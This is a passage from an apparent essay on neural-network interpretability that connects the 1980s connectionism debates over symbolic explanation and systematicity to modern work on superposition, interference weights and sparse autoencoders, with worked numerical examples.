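This correction happens while the model is working normally, so it is not a response to damage. The architecture alone does not produce it, because it appeared only gradually during training. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes the inappropriate ones.

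If a layer's closest ties are always to the next layer, the large numbers in the table form a continuous band along the diagonal, with no obvious boundary between modules. The finding also affects how researchers should describe a layer's interface, because the next layer cancels some of what a layer writes before most later layers receive it. But this pattern was absent in the GPT-2 and Phi models, so it does not explain the backup heads in the Mary-and-John circuit.

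### Whose role is it?

An attention head alone is a set of matrices that turn some vectors into others. The test that Wang and colleagues used to show that Name Movers copy names also relied on the model's first layers, which produced the vectors, and on its final matrix. Whether a head copies names therefore depends partly on the rest of the network, since the same head might copy nothing recognizable in a network that encoded names differently.

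This dependence is mild, since the codes for names and the final matrix are largely settled once training ends. Other facts about the head depend much more on its setting. Which name it copies depends on the S-Inhibition Heads, and how much removing it would harm the answer depends on the backup heads, layer normalization and the particular text. A researcher can reasonably say that a head copies names without describing the rest of the network, but to say how important the head is, the researcher would also have to specify which text the model was given and which other parts were working.

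## The dispute over symbolic explanations of connectionist networks

Philosophers and cognitive scientists faced a similar problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when neural networks were called connectionist models and many had only a few dozen units. They disagreed about symbolic explanations, which are higher-level accounts that describe thinking as a series of operations on sentence-like expressions. If the mind is a network, these explanations might be exactly right at their own level, they might be only roughly right, or the things they mention might not exist. Each view had defenders between 1988 and 1990, though defenders of the third applied it only to networks of a certain kind.

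### Networks as implementations

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) compared two machines that infer A from "A and B". The first, which they call Classical, writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The second is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". On the tape, "A and B" contains "A" as a part, and the machine responds to that part. The network's "A and B" node has no meaningful parts. Its label does, but the network would run the same way under any other label, just as GPT-2 small would if nobody had called its heads name copiers. The same is true if the node is really a pattern over many neurons, because those neurons need not mean anything separately.

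Fodor and Pylyshyn call parts with meanings of their own constituents. They argue that thoughts must have constituents because thought is systematic: we do not find people who can think that John loves the girl but cannot think that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from a phrase book could easily know one of these sentences without the other. If both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement, it is no surprise that people who can have one can have the other. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

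1. Human thought is systematic.
2. The explanation must be that mental representations have constituents and that mental processes respond to them.
3. A network without such constituents cannot explain systematic thought, and a network with them implements a Classical architecture.
4. Connectionism is therefore either inadequate as a theory of thought or a theory of how the brain implements a Classical one.

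A network implements a symbolic architecture if its activations carry out the symbolic operations, as a computer's circuits carry out a program. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a VAX, a computer of the time, is a network of threshold-like elements, even though it processes representations in the conventional way. Anyone explaining what its program did can ignore the voltages, because once the symbols are fixed, the voltages make no further difference to the result. Fodor and Pylyshyn compare this to geology, which has its own principles about rocks and rivers no matter how well anyone models the molecules.

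Fodor and Pylyshyn also say that it is much better to understand both the psychological principles and their implementation in the brain than to understand only one. An explanatory reductionist would agree. Kitcher could agree too, and call the account of the implementation an explanatory extension. If Fodor and Pylyshyn are right, the symbolic explanation is true and psychologists can state it without mentioning neurons, but this leaves open whether neural detail would improve it.

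Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The important claim is then the second half of step 3, that any network with constituents merely implements a Classical architecture.

### Symbols as approximations

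Smolensky (1988) rejected that claim in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*. In the networks he had in mind, numerical variables stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use, at a level between symbols and neurons. He accepted that people sometimes follow rules deliberately, but held that intuitive thinking generally has a complete and precise description only at this intermediate level, and that symbolic descriptions of it are approximations. He compared symbolic models to classical mechanics and connectionist models to quantum mechanics, which is more accurate and covers more cases. In his commentary *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, McCarthy (1987) considered Smolensky's conjecture that the symbolic level is not self-sufficient especially worth exploring.

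If a network implements a set of symbolic rules, a departure from the rules is a malfunction, as when a computer gives the wrong sum because a chip has overheated. If the rules only approximate the network, departures are part of its normal behaviour, and explaining them requires looking at the activations. The activations then make a difference even when the symbols are fixed, so conditional irrelevance fails at least some of the time. Practical autonomy can still hold, since Strevens requires only that higher-level predictions be accurate, not exact. Psychologists could reasonably leave the activations to other researchers as long as departures were rare or did not affect what the psychologists were explaining.

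### Roles and fillers

Smolensky also proposed a way for a network to represent constituents without storing them as separate symbols. In his tensor-product encoding, a structure has roles (such as the one who loves and the one who is loved) and fillers (such as John and the girl). Each role and filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. To represent the whole structure, one adds these bindings.

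In a small example, the vector (2, 1) represents John and (1, 3) represents the girl. The vector (1, 1) represents the role of lover and (1, −1) the role of loved. The example omits the verb because it is the same in both sentences.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The girl as loved | 1 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| **John loves the girl** | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
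| The girl as lover | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| John as loved | 2 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| **The girl loves John** | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |

No unit is dedicated to John or to the girl, and units 1 and 3 have the same activations for both sentences. But a later part of the network can still recover the vector for the person who loves by averaging the activations of units 1 and 2 and those of units 3 and 4. For "John loves the girl", this gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (4 − 2)/2 = 1, which is John's vector. Half the difference within each pair gives (1, 3), the girl's vector.

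Fodor and Pylyshyn had considered a simpler scheme with one indivisible feature for "John as lover" and another for "John as loved". They objected that nothing connects the two features, so the scheme could not explain why anyone who can represent one can also represent the other. The tensor-product encoding meets this objection because it builds both bindings from the same vector for John.

This example is exact only because the roles are at right angles. If the role of loved were (1, −0.5), the same averages would give (2.25, 1.75) for the lover, which is John plus a quarter of the girl. A process that chose the nearest filler would still choose John, so the symbolic description "it retrieves the lover" would still be right. With other fillers, or after several such steps, the mixture might lead to a wrong answer that the symbolic description could not explain.

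### Can constituents like these have effects?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin objected that Smolensky's constituents are not real enough to explain anything. When a Classical machine writes "John loves the girl", it also writes "John", and that inscription can affect what happens next. But when the network represents the same sentence, its activations are (3, 1, 4, −2). The pattern for John as lover, (2, 2, 1, 1), does not occur, so it cannot cause anything. One can also split (3, 1, 4, −2) into two vectors in any number of other ways. They also argued that even if a network can use the encoding systematically, nothing in the encoding requires it to, whereas the systematicity of thought seems to be no accident.

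Smolensky later granted that only activations have causal effects inside the network. He held that the constituents still explain something, because they are needed to say which function the network computes and why it behaves systematically. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, Fodor (1997) described the later proposal as using vectors to encode Classical trees (diagrams of how an expression is built from its parts), and argued that it still did not work. *On being systematically connectionist* surveyed several networks that were supposed to meet the challenge, and reported no known case of a major defender of the Classical view conceding in print.

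Both sides may have been too willing to accept that a cause must be a separate item. Suppose an experimenter replaces John with the girl as the lover and keeps the loved one the same, changing the activations from (3, 1, 4, −2) to (2, 0, 6, 0). A later part of the network that takes the average of each pair now receives (1, 3), which represents the girl, while a part that takes half the difference of each pair still receives (1, 3). The intervention has changed who fills one role and affected only the part that uses that role. On Woodward's account, this makes the filler a cause of what that part does. The filler is also real, since it consists of averages of actual activations, much as a gas's temperature depends on the average energy of its molecules.

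This defence works only if the rest of the network responds to each role separately. If later parts combine the four activations in some other way, John is a constituent only in the analyst's calculations. Fodor and McLaughlin were therefore right that the encoding alone does not give constituents any effects, but they could not rule out such effects without examining the parts of the network that use the encoding.

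### Sixteen propositions, then seventeen

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, asked what would follow if networks were the right models of memory itself, and not just of how the brain implements it. Common sense explains what people do by their beliefs and desires. According to Ramsey and colleagues, such explanations assume propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have meanings and help to cause behaviour and other beliefs. This sense of modularity is unrelated to Fodor's modules or to whether an attention head is a module.

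Functional discreteness means that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time, and that a belief can be active on one occasion and inactive on another. For example, Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either at her office. On the common-sense view, she may go there only because she wants to see her assistant, even if wanting to send the e-mail would have been reason enough on another day.

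To show that a network might store information differently, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small one, Network A, to judge sixteen propositions such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had sixteen input units, four hidden units, and one output unit. Eight of the inputs encoded the animal and the other eight encoded the property attributed to it. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for all ten true propositions and below 0.1 for all six false ones. It also generalized to propositions outside its training set, correctly judging that cats have legs and that cats do not have scales.

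Each judgement depends on many weights, and each weight contributes to many judgements. Ramsey and colleagues therefore thought it made no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in some other judgement. They then trained a second network, Network B, on the same sixteen propositions plus a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences could be identified as the added proposition.

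The comparison is less informative than it looks, because two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions from different starting weights would probably also differ in many places. Adding the seventeenth proposition to Network A while disturbing the others as little as possible would have been a better test. But the main argument does not depend on Network B:

1. Common sense holds that beliefs are propositionally modular.
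2. In a network with widely distributed storage, no separable part or state stores one proposition and takes part in some judgements but not in others.
3. If such networks are the right psychological models of memory, they therefore contain nothing that beliefs could be.
4. If a better theory has no place for the things an older theory mentioned, and nothing much like them, those things do not exist. Chemists concluded this about phlogiston, a substance that burning was once supposed to release.
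5. So if such networks are the right psychological models of memory, there are no beliefs.

Ramsey and colleagues did not claim that such networks are the right models. They expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome the argument, because anyone who is sure that beliefs exist can use it to reject the networks.

Ramsey and colleagues also answered critics who looked for beliefs in the hidden units. The proposition "Dogs have fur" produces its own pattern of activity in these units, but the pattern disappears when the next proposition arrives, whereas people keep thousands of beliefs they are not using. A disposition to produce the pattern would last longer, but Ramsey and colleagues argued that it depends on the same weights as all the network's other dispositions, so one disposition cannot be active while another is inactive. They conceded that the network might have a hidden code that stores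 each proposition separately, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely to exist.

### Clusters and separate contributions

Some philosophers denied the first premise, arguing that common sense makes no assumptions about how the mind stores beliefs. Two other replies targeted the second premise and are more relevant to interpretability.

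Ramsey and colleagues claimed that the different networks that store "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that connectionist theory can describe. The philosopher Andy Clark replied that they had looked for shared structure only among units and weights, and that connectionists also use cluster analysis, which is a legitimate higher level of description. The standard example was NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Researchers recorded the activations of its hidden units for each pairing of a letter with a sound, grouped the most similar patterns, then grouped those groups, and so on. The vowels ended up in one large group and the consonants in another. Networks that started from different random weights produced much the same groups, although their final weights were quite different.

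This is a good reply to the claim that the networks have nothing in common. It is a weaker reply to the claim about discreteness, because a cluster describes activations during processing and does not identify a stored belief that could be active in one judgement and idle in the next.

Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel addressed discreteness in 1994. They accepted that the same units and weights can store several things, but denied that all of these must be active together, and they built a network as a counterexample. An even simpler example is an output unit that has two inputs with weights (3, 1). These weights are the sum of (2, 2), which stores a response to the input (1, 1), and (1, −1), which stores a response to the input (1, −1).

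| Input | Contribution of (2, 2) | Contribution of (1, −1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both weights help store both responses, but only one stored response contributes to each output. Changing the weights to (2, 2) erases the second response. This changes every weight in the network, as might happen between Networks A and B, but the output for (1, 1) is still 4. A difference spread over all the weights can therefore be the loss of just one stored item.

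The example shows that shared weights don't always imply joint activity, but it doesn't show that Network A stores its propositions separately. The contributions separate in the example because the two inputs are at right angles. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each activate eight input units, six of which they share. This overlap probably helps the network judge new propositions about familiar animals, but also makes it harder to tell which stored proposition was responsible for a judgement.

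### From toy networks to language models

Millière and Buckner think that deep networks have revived the old philosophical issues and raised new ones. They also give a reason to be careful with Clark's reply. Finding information in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does nothing with the word. NETtalk, similarly, could have clusters of vowels and consonants that it does not use. To find out, researchers would have to move an activation from one cluster to another and see whether the sound changes to match.

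In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), Duede reaches a conclusion closer to that of Ramsey and colleagues. He finds no general justification for believing that the units, layers and weights of a trained network stand for individual aspects of whatever the network models. He compares deep networks to highly idealized models, such as the grids of points that physicists have used to simulate fluids. The grid as a whole represents the fluid's flow, but anyone who interpreted its points as parts of the fluid would draw false conclusions. Duede intends his claims to cover transformers too. Even without a general justification, however, there can be good evidence about particular parts, such as Wang and colleagues' experiments on the Name Mover Heads.

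These heads copy a name from the sentence in front of them and do not store facts from one text to the next, so they do not refute Ramsey and colleagues' claim about beliefs. But both cases raise the question of whether one can separate a part's contribution from everything else that the same neurons and weights do. In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues could reasonably ask their critics to produce evidence of a hidden code. Researchers can now patch and ablate a network as often as they like, so anyone who claims that the code is absent also needs to have looked for it.

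Such experiments also bear on whether a network implements a symbolic procedure or only approximates one. The circuit in GPT-2 small can be described as a symbolic procedure that finds the name occurring twice, excludes it and copies the other. Its earlier heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name rather than the name itself, which resembles Smolensky's separation of roles from fillers. But the procedure doesn't explain the model's errors when an extra sentence repeated "Mary", since a program that followed it exactly would have found two repeated names and nothing to copy. On this evidence, the symbolic description is an approximation. Even a good match would not have shown that the network implements the procedure, because Sutter and colleagues' unrestricted maps easily produced good matches.

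Forster and Saidel's point carries over to the extent that a model's stored contributions don't interfere with one another. A network with two inputs can keep two stored responses completely separate. In a language model with superposition, some directions must overlap, so an input meant for one also slightly activates others.

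## How superposition makes parts depend on one another

A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, so storing a third feature causes interference, where reading one direction also picks up part of the signal for another. A network can tolerate this when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. For example, most sentences do not mention Martin Luther King, most do not describe music, and very few do both.

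### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case. A single neuron stores two features, f₁ and f₂, each of which is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Its activation is h = f₁ − f₂. A later part reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If only the first feature is active, h is 1 and the readings are (1, 0). If only the second is active, h is −1 and the readings are (0, 1). The readings are wrong only when both features are active, because the two signals then cancel and both readings are 0.

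The alternative is to reserve the neuron for the first feature and ignore the second. That gives one error whenever the second feature occurs, or *p* errors per input on average. Sharing the neuron gives two errors whenever the features coincide, or 2*p*² per input on average. Sharing therefore produces fewer errors whenever *p* is below one half, and one-fiftieth as many when *p* is 0.01.

This depends on the readout as well as the inputs. The ReLU removes the negative signal that one feature adds to the other's readout. Shi and colleagues show that a linear readout could account for at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the two were.

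Larger layers have more room than this example suggests, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), when *k* features are active in a layer with *d* dimensions, the interference in one reading is of the order of √(k/d). With 10 active features and 1,000 dimensions, the interference is about a tenth of the size of the signal.

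### The toy models of 2022

Most current work on superposition starts from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which aimed to show unambiguously that superposition happens in neural networks. The paper did not claim that the idea was new, since it is close to older work on distributed representations and on recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features and then restore it. Each feature was zero with a chosen probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compressed the list *x* into fewer dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, expanded it again:

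x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training reduced the squared difference between x′ and *x*, giving more weight to some features than to others. In one experiment, the network had five features and two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and did not store the others. When each feature was zero 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the networks never stored more features than they had dimensions.

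Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between the benefit of representing another feature and the cost of interference. If only one feature is active, negative interference costs nothing because the ReLU removes it, which is why opposite directions are such an effective arrangement. They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature receives:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²

Here wᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, and ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1. A feature with its own dimension scores 1, and one in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Each of three features arranged in a triangle scores 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3. As the features became sparser, the networks tended to jump between arrangements like these instead of changing smoothly.

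The networks also put features that always occurred together at right angles if there was room, and features that never occurred together in opposite directions. Another version had a ReLU on the compressed layer as well, which makes it meaningful to speak of neurons there, and had five neurons for ten features. When the features were dense, each neuron responded to one feature. As the features became sparser, more of the neurons responded to several, until all of them did.

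Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks. The basic result has held up. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) takes the toy models to have shown that superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations. But Shi and colleagues review several later findings that narrow the original picture:

- A neuron that responds to several features is not proof of superposition. Rotating two perpendicular directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features without any interference. Random starting weights can also lead to such neurons in networks that have a dimension to spare for every feature.
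- The neat polygons depend on how one trains the network. A similar model with a different loss formed one large block of overlapping directions, and correlated features can form clusters or rings in which the overlap helps.
- Some features in language models lie along curves or occupy several dimensions, as the days of the week seem to.

### Three features in two neurons

The triangle is small enough to work out completely. Suppose two neurons store three features, each either 0 or 1, in directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

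w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

To read a feature, a later part of the network projects the two activations onto that feature's direction and applies a ReLU. Multiplying any two of these directions entry by entry and adding the products gives −½, so the reading of feature 1 is

r₁ = ReLU(f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃)

and the other two readings follow the same pattern. The last column of the table gives the readings after an experimenter deletes neuron 1 by setting its activation to zero.

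| Active features | Activations of neurons 1 and 2 | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 | Readings without neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 0.87 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.75, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | −1, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, every reading is exactly right. With two active, each reads as half its true value. With all three active, the directions cancel and the layer looks the same as when none is. Shi and colleagues point out that no method of reading the layer can distinguish all three features being active from none being active.

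Neuron 1 affects more than feature 1, the feature it might seem to encode from the first row. Deleting the neuron erases feature 1 but also changes the reading of feature 2. When feature 2 is active alone, its reading falls from 1 to 0.75. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the reading of feature 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and when features 2 and 3 are active, it falls from 0.5 to 0. An experimenter could report that neuron 1 supports feature 2, suppresses it, or has no effect on it, depending on which other features were present. In the four-neuron layer for animals, by contrast, the sign of a neuron's effect does not depend on what else is in the input.

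Neuron 2 is no easier to label. Deleting it doesn't change the readings when feature 1 is active alone. But feature 2 alone and feature 3 alone then both give readings of 0, 0.25 and 0.25, so the layer can no longer distinguish them.

The argument for treating a network's components as black boxes fails here because it assumed that they have stable interfaces. Neuron 1 has an interface of a sort, since it always passes on the number f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃. But it has no interface for one role, such as encoding feature 1, that is independent of its other roles. For example, an activation of 0 can mean that no feature is active or that all three are.

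The same is true of the layer as a whole. It reliably passes on two numbers, but what they indicate about feature 1 depends on features 2 and 3. If one group of researchers studied how the layer handles feature 1 and another studied feature 2, each would have to account for the other's feature.

### How often the interface holds

A researcher might set the neurons aside and describe only the readings, for example by saying that the layer passes on the value of feature 1. This description is correct when feature 1 is active and the other two are not. If each feature is active independently with probability *p*, the probability that an active feature has a correct reading is

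(1 − p)²

which is 98 percent when *p* is 0.01, 81 percent when it is 0.1, and 49 percent when it is 0.3. An inactive feature always reads 0, as it should, because the others can only push its reading below zero. In this layer, then, interference can hide a feature but cannot create the appearance of one.

Autonomy is therefore a matter of degree here, and it depends on the inputs as well as the network, since the weights are the same whether the description is right 98 percent or 49 percent of the time. A description that is right 98 percent of the time could count as accurate in Strevens's sense for many purposes, but one that is right only 49 percent of the time could not.

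A coarser description of the interface can be more stable. Suppose the later part only checks whether a reading exceeds 0.25. It detects an active feature even if one other is present, and fails only if all three features are active. The probability of a correct result is 1 − p², which is 99.99 percent when p is 0.01 and 91 percent when p is 0.3. However, the researcher gives up any claim about the size of the reading.

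These figures assume that the features are independent. If feature 2 were present in half the cases where feature 1 is, the reading of feature 1 would be exactly right in at most half of those cases, however rare both features were. Training tends to reduce this problem by placing features that occur together at right angles to each other, but three directions in two dimensions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

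In a large layer, a feature may overlap with many others. If it overlapped with 100 features, each independently active on 1 percent of inputs, they would all be inactive, and the reading exact, on only 37 percent of inputs. But with many dimensions, each overlap can be much smaller than in the triangle, so most readings would be slightly off instead of wrong by half. Whether these small errors matter depends on how precisely later parts of the network need to read the feature.

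### Computing with shared neurons

So far the two neurons only store features. A network can also compute in superposition, carrying out more operations than it has neurons by using the same neurons and weights for several operations. For example, the absolute value of a number x is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so computing it for one feature normally takes two neurons. Elhage and colleagues found that when the features were sparse, networks with fewer than two neurons per feature learned to share neurons between features. Some neurons also excited outputs unrelated to the active feature, and other neurons cancelled this unwanted effect.

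Kaarel Hänni and colleagues showed in 2024 how to do this on a larger scale. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the construction computes "A and B" for every pair of inputs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs, adds up the active ones, subtracts 1, and applies a ReLU. It fires when at least two of its inputs are active, but its activation doesn't show which ones. To find out whether A and B are both active, one averages the activations of all the neurons connected to both.

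Suppose each neuron is connected to each input with probability 0.1. If only A and B are active, every neuron in the average outputs 1. If only A and C are active, the average is about 0.1, because only the tenth of these neurons that are also connected to C fire. A reader with a threshold of one half is correct in both cases. But if A occurs together with nine inputs other than B, the average rises to about 0.9, and the reader wrongly detects both A and B. As with storage, the interface works only while few inputs are active.

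Computing features takes far more resources than storing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) prove that for a broad class of problems, including pairwise operations like these, computing *m* features requires at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. Storing *m* features needs only about log m dimensions, if no more than a fixed number are active at once. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would take about 20 dimensions to store and 4,500 neurons to compute. A network at this lower bound would compute more than 200 features per neuron. As Shi and colleagues stress, the bound applies to an architecture that can be set up to compute any member of a large family of functions. A network built for one particular function may need less.

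Sharing also tends to make errors occur in groups. Li and colleagues study readers that compute all the pairwise operations from one stored vector. If interference badly distorts the reading of one feature, it can cause errors in every operation that uses that feature. When few enough features are active and the readers use a fixed threshold midway between the right and wrong answers, making the average number of errors approach zero requires twice as many dimensions as making the probability of getting every output right approach one.

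The average number of errors per input can differ greatly from the number on a typical input. If one input in a thousand produces 5,000 errors and the others produce none, the average is 5 errors per input, even though 99.9 percent of inputs have none. This clustering makes it harder to treat interference as harmless noise, because Strevens's argument that small effects cancel out requires them to be approximately independent, and errors that occur together on the same input are not.

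### The dispute over compressed computation

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. The obvious solution is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the other 50. Their network did better, which suggested it was computing more functions than it had neurons.

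Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to something else. The network received its inputs through fixed random directions that overlapped slightly, and a side connection carried the same mixture to the output. They showed that this was equivalent to training a simpler network on the target

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

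where M mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. When they set M to zero, the network did no better than the obvious solution. When they took a network trained with the mixing and continued its training without it, the advantage disappeared immediately. The network had apparently been using its neurons to fit the mixture. Shi and colleagues note that these results come from single training runs, and Bhagat and colleagues did not fully work out what the network was doing.

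Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing. When they trained their network to minimize squared error, as is normal, it still learned half the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. They then switched to the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors much more heavily. Suppose one network has an error of 1 on half the functions and 0 on the others, while a second has an error of 0.8 on all of them. Squared error favours the first network, with an average of 0.5 against 0.64, but the fourth power favours the second, with an average of 0.41 against 0.5.

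With the new penalty, the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. The best solution without shared neurons had a loss about 26 times as high. Each input activated its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 combinations. To test whether these combinations identified the inputs, the researchers placed the activation values from one input on the neurons of another. In every pair tested, the strongest output was the one for the second input.

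This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, at least in a network with one hidden layer. Deleting one neuron would remove roughly a fifth of the combination that computes each of about 11 functions, so a label naming a single function would not describe what that neuron does. The outputs were also systematically too small. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain this as a response to interference, because shrinking every output limits how much it leaks into the others. The size of one function's output therefore depends on the presence of the rest.

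A related experiment suggests that sharing isn't just a response to a shortage of neurons. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a network trained to compute every pairwise "and" used additional neurons to spread each computation more widely, which reduced its error.

### Interference in the weights

Overlapping directions also affect the weights between features. In the triangle, the matrix WᵀW gives the strength of the connection from each feature to each reading. A layer that only had to copy its features would need a 1 from each feature to its own reading and 0 everywhere else. The triangle has −½ instead of each 0. The task does not require feature 1 to suppress feature 2, but three directions cannot fit into two dimensions without some nonzero connections between different features.

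Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call connections like these interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They think such weights may be the fundamental obstacle to describing a whole model's computation from its weights, because a researcher who sees a strong connection cannot assume it does anything useful.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* found a clear case in a one-layer transformer. The researchers replaced its neurons with units that are easier to interpret, then calculated the strength of every direct connection between tokens, units and outputs. The model correctly completes ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Any effect this connection has makes the prediction worse, but it does little damage because other paths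 through the model almost always outweigh it.

Someone who read only the weights could easily conclude that the model has learned to continue "IN" with "utions". The researchers found helpful and harmful connections at every strength, so discarding the weak ones would not have solved the problem. They had to run the model on a lot of text to learn which connections mattered. This limits the division of labour, because even a correct description of one connection can mislead researchers who don't know what the other connections do.

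### Whether interference stays small enough

One could object that this dependence matters little in practice, because sparsity keeps interference rare and networks can correct what remains. Results from the tiny language model support the claim that interference is rare. Removing the 70 percent of its connections that had the least effect raised its loss by only 0.01 nats, equivalent to making the right token about 1 percent less probable. Removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1 nats, or about 10 percent. An explanation can therefore leave out most connections with little loss of accuracy. However, the researchers estimate that the helpful connections still outnumber the original model's parameters.

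Error correction works by rounding. If a feature should read either 0 or 1, a later layer can turn 0.9 into 1 and 0.1 into 0 before the errors build up. Hänni and colleagues alternate layers that compute with layers that correct. Shi and colleagues report that this lets a network imitate a much wider sparse circuit on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, though the proof is only a sketch. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites a study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who disturbed the activations of large language models and found signs of similar error correction in particular features.

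This reply is strong for features and their directions, because if later layers clean up the readings, researchers can often describe what a layer passes on about one feature without mentioning the others. It does not help with neurons, since correction does not reduce the number of features each neuron is involved in. It also moves some of the dependence to the correcting layer, which must work for the interface to be reliable, much as a backup head's role depends on the main heads.

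Rounding can remove a small error, but it cannot recover three features whose directions have cancelled out. Interference is also small only for inputs like those the network was trained on. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake, as superposition formed. An attacker can combine many small overlaps that would rarely add up by chance.

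To find out whether a description of a particular language model holds 98 percent of the time or 49 percent, researchers would have to measure how often features with overlapping directions occur together. They can do this only after finding the directions.

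## Whether redrawing the units restores autonomy

In the triangle, neither neuron had a role of its own, but each of the three directions encoded one feature. So one reply to neurons and layers not being autonomous is that networks do have autonomous units, but researchers drew them in the wrong places. The right units might be directions, subspaces or parts of the weights. For this reply to be useful, researchers need a way to find such units in a trained network, and need to know what to conclude when two searches find different ones.

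### Sparse autoencoders

The usual tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to rebuild the activations of a larger one from a few ingredients. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the standard design:

1. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a list of numbers, f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), which is usually much longer than x. Each entry is called a latent, and the function σ keeps it at zero or above.
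2. A sparsity rule keeps most latents at zero for any one input. Some versions penalize active latents during training, while others keep only the *k* largest.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activations as x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Apart from the constant b_dec, this is a sum of fixed directions, one per latent, each multiplied by that latent's value.

Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

where S measures how far the latents are from being sparse and λ sets how much that counts. The full set of latents is called a dictionary. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it.

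An ideal autoencoder for the triangle would have three latents, one for each direction. But suppose the sparsity rule allows only one active latent at a time. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). The best reconstruction using only the first direction is (0.5, 0), which has a squared error of 0.75, and using only the second direction gives the same error. A fourth latent with the direction (0.5, 0.87) would remove this error. The training objective therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though the new latent stands for a combination of two features and the layer still encodes only three.

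Real dictionaries also leave an error, e = x − x̂. Leask and colleagues worked with eight autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, of which about 35 to 44 were active on average. When they ran the model on the largest dictionary's reconstruction, it kept 98 percent of the predictive performance that it loses when the layer's activations are set to zero. Zeroing a whole layer is a very low baseline, so 98 percent does not mean that the reconstruction is close to complete. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a worse result for GPT-4. When a reconstruction from 16 million latents replaced a single layer's activations, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10 percent of its training.

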